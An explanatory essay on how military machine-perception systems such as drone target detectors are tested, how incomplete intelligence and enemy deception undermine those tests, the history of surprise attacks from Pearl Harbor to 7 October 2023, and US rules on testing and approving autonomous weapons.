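# Machine perception in war: surprise, incomplete intelligence and the limits of testing before deployment

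## Machine perception in military systems and how it is tested

Machine perception is software that learns from examples to detect, classify or track objects in sensor data. Armed forces use it to search drone video, satellite photographs and radar images for vehicles, ships and aircraft, and to guide some weapons to their targets. The field is several decades old. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic design for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, in 1993.

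The makers of a driverless car can photograph the stop signs it will encounter, but the makers of a military system may never see some of the things it will have to recognize. An enemy hides and repaints its equipment, builds decoys and holds new types back until it needs them. Commanders still have to judge whether the system will work against these things, and before a war their main evidence is test results.

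### From image to target

A camera drone flying over farmland behind the front might carry software whose only task is to find truck-mounted anti-aircraft missile launchers. Engineers train the software on images rather than writing rules that describe a launcher. Human annotators first draw a box around each launcher in the images and label its class. The model then produces its own boxes for the same images, and a training procedure compares them with the annotators' labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. This is supervised learning. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns testers that these generally have no straightforward interpretation.

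A trained model uses features, which are patterns in the pixels that help separate one class from another. Until the 2010s, engineers mostly designed these by hand. For radar, they used image texture and the points on a vehicle that reflect most strongly, among others. Neural networks now learn features from the images. For the launcher, these might include a row of parallel tubes and the spacing of the wheels, but also the ploughed field in which every launcher in the training images happened to stand, because training strengthens any pattern that correlates with the label. Zhou and colleagues give this as one reason radar models lose accuracy in new conditions, since correlations within one dataset may not hold outside it.

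In flight, the trained detector processes each frame and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. It sends the rest to an operator's screen, a planning program or a weapon.

A detector can only label objects using its list of classes. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) describes KIIT-MiTA, a public set of 1,700 military drone images with over 4,100 labels. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026) lists its seven classes as artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. No class is specifically for air-defence launchers, so a detector trained on this set would have to assign one to another class or draw no box around it.

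### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose testers run the drone's detector on 500 images that contain 50 launchers. With the confidence threshold at 0.5, it draws 60 boxes marked "launcher". Forty fall on launchers and twenty on fuel tankers, farm machinery and shadows. Ten launchers get no box. (A box usually counts as a hit if the area it shares with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two cover together.) The testers then raise the threshold to 0.8 and count again.

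| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40/60 = 67% | 40/50 = 80% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 5 | 30/35 = 86% | 30/50 = 60% |

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real launchers that it finds. Raising the threshold here improves precision but lowers recall, as it usually does. The right balance depends on the mission. A pilot about to cross the area cares about missed launchers, while a lawyer reviewing strikes cares about false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, helps neither of them when targets are rare. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack, which would be useless even though it would be right 99.99999 percent of the time.

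Research papers mostly report average precision, which averages precision over different levels of recall so that detectors can be compared without choosing a threshold. In a common version, testers rank the boxes by score and note the precision each time a box falls on another launcher. Suppose there are four launchers, and the ranked boxes fall on a launcher, a launcher, a tanker and a launcher, leaving one launcher without a box. Precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 3/4, the missed launcher counts as 0, and the average is 0.69. Averaging this result over all classes gives mean average precision, or "mAP". But a drone in flight uses a single threshold, and a detector with good average precision can still miss an unacceptable number of objects at that threshold.

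A detector's confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often it is right. In the example *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) uses, predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. An operator who sees "launcher, 0.8" will probably read the score that way, but the detector may not be calibrated. The last step of a typical classifier rescales its raw outputs so that they add up to one. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) points out that this makes the results satisfy the basic rules of probability but doesn't make them well calibrated. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards using labelled examples, but the correction can be relied on only in conditions like those in the examples.

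### Training distribution and operating envelope

The training distribution is the range of conditions in the training data and how often each occurs. For the launcher detector, it might consist of summer images of green launchers in the open, taken from 300 metres with one type of camera. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use, such as snow, a different lens or a net over the tubes. An unfamiliar input, called "out-of-distribution" in the technical literature, is one unlike those in the training distribution. Radar is especially sensitive to distribution shift because a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle dominate its image. Camouflage or a different configuration of the same vehicle can have similar effects.

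How often targets appear matters as much as what they look like. In the test above, one image in ten contained a launcher, and the detector raised one false alarm for every 25 images. Over a real battlefield, the drone might take 50,000 images to pass the same 50 launchers. If nothing else changes, the detector still finds 40 of them but raises 2,000 false alarms. Its precision drops from 67% to about 2% because launchers appear in a much smaller share of the images than they did in the test.

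*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), reviewing earlier work on detectors for cars, notes that thresholds tuned on familiar data do not guarantee a particular miss rate in new conditions. It also notes that recalibration can correct a detector's scores even as its accuracy falls.

One answer is to define an operating envelope, the set of conditions (places, weather, sensors, targets) in which a force approves a system for use. This works well for aircraft because behaviour changes smoothly within a given range of altitudes and speeds, and engineers can use physics to predict where to expect trouble, for instance near the speed of sound. Learned models have no such theory. Small changes in the input can cause sudden changes in the output, and according to the Department of Defense guidebook, failures may be scattered throughout the conditions of interest rather than concentrated at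 the edges. Testers therefore cannot assume that a detector that works at 200 metres and at 400 metres also works at 300. An envelope for the launcher detector is still worth writing down, but it is more a record of the conditions tested than a guide to where the detector is safe.

### How gaps in intelligence enter

Incomplete intelligence is information about the enemy or the battlefield that is missing, out of date, wrong or planted. It affects a perception system by at least three routes, and testing the detector may reveal none of them.

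The plainest problem is that no images exist. Labelled military data are scarce even for well-known equipment. *AutoDetect* (2025), which presents a method for catching tampered training data, uses its own military dataset, assembled from online sources, of 1,456 images in three classes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) still calls the recognition of military vehicles a considerable challenge, since most methods build on public, largely civilian data. There may be no images at all of a launcher that the enemy has kept under a roof. A competent enemy will know to keep such data scarce or out of date. In *The Battle with Data* (2022), Whitty, a US Marine officer, advises American units to do the same by tracking what an adversary could have photographed or recorded, using shielded hangars, and changing paint or radio signatures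 so that old data no longer match.

Engineers can fill some of the gap with synthetic images, but these help only if the relationships the model learns to rely on also hold in real images. Developers seldom know in advance which relationships those will be. If nobody has seen a launcher, developers also have no real images of it to compare with the synthetic ones.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. Radar annotation takes expertise, and annotators make mistakes when something partly covers the object or when two classes look alike. Suppose analysts labeled inflatable decoys as launchers in the training images, and ten of the 50 "launchers" in the test images are also decoys. If a detector marks all ten as launchers, the test counts them as correct detections. Its recall looks fine because the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels. An enemy who knows which images a force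 collects can cause such errors deliberately.

A correct detection can still lead to disaster if the records about a place are out of date. For example, a drone might find a real launcher beside a long building that a database lists as a barracks, but the entry is three years old and the building is now a clinic. Testing the detector on images would not reveal this error, because it is in the database. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers to look for outdated, mislabelled and insufficient data, but finding an outdated entry still requires someone with newer information about the building.

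### What an error can cause

The consequences of a false alarm depend on what receives it. A detector by itself only marks images. If it mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher, an analyst loses a minute, but an aircraft may fly into range of a launcher that the detector missed.

A decision-support system sorts information and recommends options, such as targets, to people who decide. It may combine the detector's boxes with radio intercepts, maps and records, and then rank the results. In such a system, the misidentified tanker becomes an entry on a target list. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes this risk as indirect, because harm follows only if a person acts on the false identification. That protection depends on how carefully the person checks, and people tend to accept a machine's output with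 too little checking, which is known as automation bias. A missed launcher is even harder to catch than a false identification, because it never appears on the list the person reviews.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the strike is triggered when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not use machine learning. Mines and some of the guns that defend ships against missiles fit the definition, but a missile that merely locks on to a launcher the operator has picked does not. Because no operator has to approve the strike, a false alarm can trigger it directly and may kill someone before anyone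 looks at the image. Forces have so far limited this danger mostly by restricting what they target and where. The ICRC finds that they typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always under live human supervision, though it also finds that these limits are loosening.

### Tests before fielding

Test and evaluation means collecting evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. Armed forces usually divide it into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether the product meets its technical specifications. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as focusing on tactics and operating concepts. For the launcher detector, a developmental test might measure recall on stored images, while an operational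 test would put the drone in the air with soldiers at the controls and a launcher crew trying to hide. The results can differ, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Testing learned systems requires particular care over data, because a model can do well on images used to develop it. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model on training data, tune it on validation data, and share a test set with the testers. Only the testers hold the fourth, independent test set, which shares no images with the others and must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. The manual also requires tests of the model inside the complete system and with its human users, including whether those users notice when it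 behaves unexpectedly. This work takes skilled staff, but the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing went from 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO.

Test results alone do not justify fielding a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes what else is needed using an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The paper is about AI agents that plan and act over many steps, but assurance cases are older and fit a detector equally well. The claim states what must hold for the system to be acceptable, for example that the detector finds at least three in four launchers over open farmland in daylight. The evidence is what testers observed, here that the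 detector found 40 launchers out of 50. The argument explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

People most easily leave out the argument that connects test evidence to a claim about fielded use. The evidence comes from a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and with particular measures. Richard and colleagues hold that it supports such a claim only as far as each of these matches operational reality. For the launcher, that means asking whether the drone runs the software that the testers examined or a version that engineers compressed to fit a smaller computer. It also means asking whether the 500 images resemble the fields, season and light of the actual campaign, and whether the enemy will park its launchers as the test crew did. Engineers can check which software is on the drone,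 but the enemy decides how to park its launchers, possibly after the tests are over.

There are three views on what to do about this, and they differ on how much can be concluded about use in war from tests before deployment. The first is that sufficiently thorough and realistic testing can support such conclusions, and that forces should complete it before they field a system. The second is that no collection of examples can cover what an enemy may do, so states should limit what these systems may do, however well they score. The third is that forces should field systems early, expect some of them to fail, and correct them faster than the enemy can change.

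## Surprise in the history of war

Commanders who rely on test results assume that the enemy will do roughly what the testers expected. How safe that assumption is depends partly on how often and in what ways enemies have surprised prepared forces. Such surprises still happen. As recent examples, the Modern War Institute at West Point lists Ukraine's resilience in 2022, which surprised both Russia and the United States; the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023; and Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025.

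### Why warnings fail

Much of the theory began with Pearl Harbor. In 1941 the United States was reading Japan's diplomatic code and still failed to foresee the attack. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, gave the best-known explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), borrowing the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence of what the enemy will actually do. Noise is everything else that reaches the analysts, including evidence for attacks that never come. American officials had signals about Pearl Harbor, but as the History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts, they also had intelligence suggesting that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made them less watchful, and they found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Until the attack,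 the reports that mattered were hard to tell from the rest.

Some of the noise may have been more informative than it seemed. American listeners had lost track of the Japanese carriers' radio traffic by early December, and many took this to mean that the ships were in home waters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) reanalysed the case with Bayesian reasoning, which revises a probability as evidence arrives, and concluded that the silence carried considerable information. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose analysts put the chance of a carrier attack at 2%, and expect silence 90% of the time before such an attack but only 30% of the time otherwise. Once they notice the silence, the chance becomes (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3), or about 6%. An attack is still unlikely, but it is nearly three times as likely as before, which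 might justify more patrols when a fleet is at stake.

In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts examined cases from the middle of the twentieth century, including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He argued that surprise attacks succeed mainly because political leaders disbelieve the warnings their intelligence services give them. Leaders often have sensible reasons to hesitate. Mobilization is expensive, it may provoke the attack it is meant to stop, and the last alarm may have been false. Betts also treated surprise as a matter of degree, since a government can expect a war and still be wrong about the week it will start. If he is right, collecting more intelligence will help less than deciding in advance how to respond to an ambiguous warning.

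Michael Handel, who taught strategy at the US Naval War College, was even more pessimistic. An enemy can create noise and will plant lies in the channel that analysts trust most, so even a good report is open to doubt. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if the state mobilizes and the enemy then calls off its attack, which makes the next warning harder to believe. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, gives most weight to what he calls Handel's risk paradox. The more reckless an operation looks, the less the victim expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Handel concluded that the study of surprise had done little to improve warning and had mostly explained why surprise is almost always unavoidable.

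### Whaley's count

Most of these arguments come from a handful of famous cases. For *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) instead collected every case he could find between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He found 68 cases from 16 wars. For comparison, he added 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. He defined deception by what the attacker intended and surprise by what the victim failed to predict, so either could occur without the other.

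| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 49 | 25 |
| Surprise only | 11 | 19 |
| Deception only | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 67 | 47 |

Deception accompanied 49 of the 60 strategic surprises, or 82%, and 49 of the 56 strategic deceptions ended in surprise. Deception was less common in the tactical examples, where it accompanied 25 of 44 surprises. The table omits one strategic case, the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which came too late to be included.

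Whaley's cases fit what Wohlstetter and Betts had argued about warning. The victim had some more or less specific warning in every case. False alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprises but only 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of those 17, the alarm was correct when sent, but the attacker then postponed. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, was among the agents who lost credibility this way shortly before sending warnings that turned out to be right. Whaley found that attackers delayed 44% of the operations that had a planned date.

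Whaley found that attackers who achieved surprise inflicted about 5.3 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.1 for attackers who did not, after he removed the most extreme tenth of his cases. Attackers lost 35 of the 59 battles fought without surprise, but only one out of 50 when they surprised the victim in at least three ways at once, for example about the time, the place and the size of the force.

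The link between deception and surprise is probably weaker than the table suggests. About halfway through his research, Whaley began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. He would therefore have found more deception in surprise attacks than in other operations even if it had been equally common in both. His comparison group exaggerates the link further, because he chose those 53 operations for having neither surprise nor deception. He acknowledges that such operations are badly under-represented and that these counts cannot prove cause. The counts do show that deception was routine in major operations, so a force that tests its sensors only against opponents who do not try to mislead them is testing under unusual conditions.

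### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur, after Israeli intelligence had watched both armies mass for weeks. Aerial photographs showed the build-up along the Suez Canal. In the two days before the attack, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries, and late on 5 October an Israeli agent close to the Egyptian president warned that war would begin the next day. Wirtz calls these warnings a startling array of high-quality signals.

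Israeli military intelligence interpreted the warning signs using an assumption that Israelis later called "the Concept": Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit Israel's airfields, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The assumption had a sound basis in intelligence about Egyptian thinking, but President Anwar Sadat had dropped the requirement for those weapons about a year earlier. Analysts who still believed the Concept thought the troops at the canal were taking part in an exercise that Egypt had announced. Israel had also mobilized in the spring, when no attack followed, and few people wanted to repeat the expense. It began calling up most of its reserves only on the morning of the attack, which came about four hours earlier than expected.

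Israeli forces met a different kind of surprise in the first days of fighting, when Egyptian infantry crossed the canal with large numbers of Saggers, Soviet anti-tank missiles that a soldier steers to the target through a trailing wire. The Israeli army knew about the Sagger but had not expected foot soldiers to carry so many, to combine them with rocket-propelled grenades, and to hold their ground against tanks that advanced with little infantry or artillery support. An Israeli counterattack on 8 October failed with heavy losses.

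The warning receivers on Israeli aircraft did not register the continuous radar beam that guided the SA-6, a mobile Soviet anti-aircraft missile, so pilots could come under attack without any alert. The SA-6 batteries also moved often, and other batteries, older missiles and guns protected them. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in the war, many in the first few days, but its forces adapted quickly enough to go on the offensive before the ceasefire.

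Software trained on a 1972 photograph of a Sagger missile could have correctly labelled one taken in October 1973, because the missile looked the same. An Israeli tank commander would not have learned from the label that this familiar weapon had become much more dangerous. With the SA-6, the aircraft's sensor received a kind of signal it had not been designed to recognize, and the pilot took the lack of a warning to mean he was safe.

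### 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began. Israel had built a barrier along the border with cameras, radar and other sensors, and with remote-controlled machine guns that soldiers fired from rooms further back. The barrier seemed so capable that the army kept fewer troops nearby.

The warnings were again good. According to Wirtz, Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the Hamas plan, which it codenamed "Jericho Wall", at least a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it, and soldiers monitoring the border steadily reported rehearsals for breaching the fence. Senior officers didn't dispute these reports, but they judged that Hamas could break through in only a few places and that the army would easily deal with anything larger. Hamas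 encouraged this belief by using lines it knew were compromised to talk about its decision not to fight, while it discussed the real plan through couriers and secure landlines. Wirtz quotes Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser, as saying that "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible", and the army apparently had no plan for a large surprise attack.

The attack began under heavy rocket fire. Small drones dropped explosives on communications towers, cameras and remote-controlled guns, and gunmen shot out other cameras. Operators in the control rooms lost their video feeds and much of their ability to fire. Hamas then broke through the barrier in about 30 places. Roughly 4,000 attackers took part, and the border units were at half strength because of a holiday. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

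For months before the attack, the surveillance system accurately showed Israeli soldiers the rehearsals for it, but their superiors misjudged what the rehearsals meant. On the day of the attack, many of the cameras and guns stopped working. The attack's success did not depend on the system misidentifying anything, and a test of how well software recognizes people at a fence would have revealed neither problem. A test in which a hostile team tried to blind the whole system might have revealed its dependence on exposed towers, since cheap drones that drop explosives were already familiar from Ukraine and elsewhere.

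### What surprise changes for a sensor

The two attacks on Israel combined several kinds of surprise. Whaley distinguishes five: whether an attack will come, when, where, in what strength, and by what means. He calls the last "style", which covers new tactics as well as new weapons. The Hoover Institution similarly separates unexpected timing and location from new weapons and unconventional tactics. In practice, an attack often surprises mainly in one of these ways. Cancian (2018), in *This Isn’t the Surprise You Were Expecting*, cites Pearl Harbor as a surprise about location, since American leaders expected a war, and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 as a surprise about timing.

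These categories describe what a commander gets wrong, but for machine perception it also matters whether the software's input data change. The percentages below are the shares of Whaley's 108 surprises that involved each kind, and they add up to more than 100 because most attacks involved several.

| Surprise about | Share | What changes in the sensor's data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | 33% | Usually nothing |
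| When | 66% | Nothing, unless the hour or season brings unfamiliar light or weather |
| Where | 72% | The background, or whether any sensor covers the area |
| Strength | 57% | The number of visible objects, if the enemy hides some or adds dummies |
| Means | 26% | Possibly the object, the signal or the sensor itself, but sometimes nothing |

Suppose an enemy parks 30 missile launchers near the border, announces an exercise and then attacks. The drone's launcher detector can draw 30 correct boxes both the day before the war and the day it starts, and nothing in the images distinguishes the two days. Better recognition would only make commanders surer of a count they may already have. They need evidence about the enemy's intentions, the kind that Israeli intelligence misread in 1973.

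An attack at an unexpected time or place can also change the images a detector receives. Whaley found that 53% of the surprise attacks for which he had data began between ten at night and six in the morning, compared with 24% of attacks without surprise. Attacking at those hours to catch the defenders asleep may also give dark images to a detector trained mostly on daylight ones. An attack through a forest that the defenders thought impassable puts familiar vehicles against an unfamiliar background.

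New means have the most varied effects. Stealth aircraft, which the United States developed in secret from the 1970s, return so little of a radar's energy that an operator may see nothing to identify. In 1943 British bombers dropped strips of metal foil, called chaff, to fill German radar screens with false echoes. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) recounts that German engineers already understood chaff and had tested something similar. Their superiors stopped the work because they feared the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure, so German radar operators were unprepared when the British used chaff first. The same study quotes Handel's advice to assume that the enemy knows as much as oneself.

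Other new methods would hardly show up in an image. The German armoured attack on France in 1940 used tanks that French intelligence could recognize, and Cancian points out that France had more and better ones. The Germans gained their advantage by combining tanks with radios, motorized infantry and aircraft. Even if a detector had identified every vehicle, French commanders could still have had little idea how fast the column would move.

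Whaley's figures on deception suggest that a good detector would not have coped with every surprise, even among the roughly three-quarters that involved no new means. Attackers used camouflage to hide real installations in 47 of the operations he studied and built dummy ones in 44. Much of this served to mislead the victim about place or strength, but it worked by changing what observers and cameras could see. An enemy can therefore cause an ordinary surprise about where an attack will fall by presenting a detector with an input it has never received before. Whaley's cases end in 1968, before armies depended on automated sensors, and attacks on the sensors themselves are probably more common now.

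### Is surprise inevitable?

Scholars mostly study attacks that surprised somebody, so the cases make surprise look almost impossible to prevent. *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, observes that such attacks usually generate many studies and committee reports. Successes are far more numerous but get less attention, according to the introduction to an interview with Betts in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal.

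Whaley's finding that every surprised victim had a warning does not show how often warnings work. A state might receive 100 serious warnings over several decades and act on 80 of them, so that those attacks fail or never take place, while the other 20 attacks come as a surprise. A historian who examines only the 20 surprises will find ignored warnings every time and may conclude that warnings are useless, though they worked in 80 of the 100 cases.

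In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, compared well-known failures with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent or defeat, including military battles and terrorist plots. He found that success depended on precise warning about a particular attack and on decision-makers willing to listen. Leaders often ask for broad strategic warnings, but he found that these helped much less because they are generally too vague to create urgency.

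Before Pearl Harbor, American officials knew that war with Japan was close but had little intelligence pointing to an attack on Hawaii on a particular day. Before the Battle of Midway six months later, US Navy codebreakers worked out the target and the approximate date, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to place his carriers in ambush. If Dahl is right, the Pearl Harbor analysts had less to work with than Wohlstetter's picture of a clear signal lost in noise implies, and a better source would have helped them more than greater imagination.

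The two attacks on Israel fit Dahl's account reasonably well. In 2023 Israeli intelligence had a very specific Hamas plan but no date, and senior officers did not believe that Hamas could carry it out. However, receptiveness is difficult to measure independently of the outcome. If the only sign that leaders were unreceptive is that they failed to act, the theory comes close to saying that leaders act on warnings when they are inclined to. A terrorist plot, which the police can end with a few arrests, also differs from an invasion by an army that everyone can see. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) questions the division of warnings into successes and failures, and Handel's point about mobilization shows how hard that division can be to make. Egypt may well have postponed an attack in the spring of 1973. If so, Israel's mobilization that spring, which by October looked like a costly mistake,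 had been a reasonable response to a real danger.

Dahl's comparison shows that warning can work, but not how often, because nobody has a full list of attacks that an enemy planned and then abandoned. A force that fights a capable enemy for long enough should still expect to be surprised at some point, even if it stops most attempts. The precise warnings that helped at Midway concerned the time and place of an attack by ships of known types. An equally useful warning about a weapon that nobody has yet seen in use would have to include how it will appear to radar or a camera, which is usually harder to learn than the date of an attack.

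### Official plans for surprise

Two American studies examined what armed forces should do if they cannot prevent every surprise. A committee wrote the National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013) at the request of the head of the US Navy. The report defines surprise as an event or capability that could affect the outcome of a mission and for which "preparations are not in place". The committee calls such surprise inevitable, though this follows partly from the definition, since a prepared force would not count as surprised.

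The committee separates surprises by how much time they leave to respond. Intelligence services watch some develop over years, but the navy fails to prepare. Others, such as a new trigger for a roadside bomb, appear within hours or months. Developers of a launcher detector could use years of notice to collect images of a new launcher and retrain the model, but with only a few hours they would have to rely on what the model had already learned.

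The National Research Council proposes a continuous six-phase process to deal with both. Staff scan for early signs of new technologies and tactics, assess the danger, choose priorities and options, plan the funding and the handover to a responsible programme, field the response, and adjust how the force fights. Assessment relies heavily on red teams, groups that take the enemy's side and look for weaknesses. The committee found that nobody in the naval forces was responsible for the whole process, so threats that cut across several programmes could go unanswered. It recommended giving the job to one office, preferably an existing one because money was short.

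It also recommended making forces resilient to surprises that nobody foresees. Ships should have spare power and space so that engineers can add equipment quickly. Backup systems and radio frequencies should stay in reserve in case the enemy disables the main ones, and exercises should include unpleasant surprises so that crews learn that most surprises have a workaround. In one of the committee's scenarios, an enemy jams or dazzles the surveillance sensors on American satellites. A second source of information might help in that case, but a better-trained recognition model would make little difference.

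The evidence for these proposals is weaker than their detail suggests. The committee modelled them on three programmes that seemed to handle surprise well, including one that looks for ways an enemy might detect American missile submarines. All three had independent teams, steady funding and support from senior leaders. But the committee did not compare them with programmes that had the same advantages and failed. It studied only successes, which is the reverse of Whaley's problem. The committee also cites a finding by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that someone has almost always warned of a surprise before it happens. But in an organization as large as the US military, someone has probably warned of most things, and the board acknowledged that a correct warning can be lost among thousands of other possibilities.

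Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, led the other study, *Coping with Surprise in Great Power Conflicts* (2018), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The project first aimed to avoid surprise, but the researchers renamed it when they decided that this was impossible. Cancian thinks the United States is especially exposed. He argues, in a passage quoted by The Diplomat (2018), that status quo powers build their methods of fighting around the existing international system, which makes them vulnerable to anyone who departs from it. The study describes possible surprises without trying to predict which will happen. Breaking Defense (2018) reports one in which Russia uses big data analysis to find American submarines from tiny traces on the surface of the sea, and the US Navy refuses to believe it until it is too late.

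Cancian recommends wargames to widen what officers can imagine, experiments to test the resulting ideas, and exercises that accustom units to being surprised. He would also keep a wide range of weapons and units, so that a commander who loses one to a countermeasure has others. Once a war starts, he wants forces to collect lessons as they fight and buy new equipment quickly. This approach prepares forces more for surprise in general than for any particular surprise, and it has some support outside the military literature. RAND, an American research organization, found that people who work in highly chaotic settings, such as behind enemy lines, can hardly plan for specific surprises, so they rehearse a general-purpose response instead.

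Cancian gives unusual attention to surprises caused by the failure of a force's own equipment. American submarines entered the Second World War with torpedoes that ran too deep and often failed to explode. Crews reported the problem, but senior officers blamed poor training and shooting, and the designers denied that their new technology could be at fault. Correcting all the defects took years. The navy had tested the torpedoes before the war, but with practice warheads lighter than the real ones, so the torpedoes ran deeper in combat than they had in the tests.

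## The case for thorough testing before fielding

A single firing with a warhead of the real weight could have shown the US Navy, before the war, that its torpedoes ran too deep. Supporters of thorough testing draw lessons like this from military failures. They accept that no test can predict everything in war, but they hold that a force can approve a weapon for stated conditions if the tests are realistic, people independent of the developer judge the results, and testers repeat the work whenever the weapon or its surroundings change.

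For the launcher detector, such an approval might cover one version of the software, on one model of drone, over open farmland in daylight, against two named types of launcher. The tests have to show how the detector behaves in those conditions, but not where the enemy will attack or whether it will bring something new. The commander decides on the day whether the conditions still hold. If snow has fallen, for example, the approval no longer applies.

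Supporters also think testing makes a system more useful in combat. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), equates responsible AI with operationally effective AI and says good testing helps operators understand a system's strengths and limits. For example, a crew that knows its detector misses half the launchers parked under trees can search the woods another way.

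### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) turns this view into rules for American weapons. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the core of the 2012 version stayed the same, and that the department revised it because technology, the department's structure and the security environment had changed. US policy does not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although news reports sometimes describe it as a ban.

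Weapons under the directive must go through verification and validation, which check that they match their specification and do the job their users need, and through realistic developmental and operational testing. Together these must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". In tests of an armed version of the launcher drone, the crew playing the enemy should therefore be free to hide, put up decoys and change its routine after watching the drone for a day. A trial in which the crew parks in the open and waits would not meet the directive's requirements, even if it satisfied the specification.

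The directive defines failure broadly. Its list of causes includes jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", so an attack on the wrong object counts as a failure even if the enemy caused it. The directive does allow some risk of unintended engagements, in which a weapon uses force against people or things its commanders did not mean to attack. Minimizing failures means reducing these engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission.

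A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. These limits can reduce harm even when the tests were wrong about how well the weapon recognizes targets. Suppose the armed drone searches 100 square kilometres by itself and passes ten fuel tankers, and that in tests it mistook one tanker in 100 for a launcher. The expected number of tankers attacked is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. If the light or camouflage in the real campaign makes the error rate ten times higher, the expected number rises to 1. If the commander had confined the drone to ten square kilometres containing one tanker, the expected number would still be 0.1, even at the higher error rate (1 × 0.1). The smaller area offsets the higher error rate even though nobody foresaw its cause, but it leaves nine-tenths of the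 ground unsearched.

### Which systems need senior approval

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. What a system needs depends mainly on who selects the target:

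| System | Testing under the directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone that marks launchers for an analyst | No | No |
| Armed drone whose operator picks each launcher to attack | Yes | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that finds and attacks launchers by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |

An operator who tells a weapon to attack any launcher of a certain model has not selected a target under the directive, because a launcher model is a general class, not a particular group of vehicles. The weapon is still autonomous and needs both approvals.

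The directive does not cover the unarmed drone or decision-support systems that are not part of a weapon. Yet the same detector, with the same weaknesses, may supply a false identification that ends up on a target list. The Pentagon's operational testing manual and developmental testing guidebook cover AI in general, but senior officials must examine the evidence only for certain weapons.

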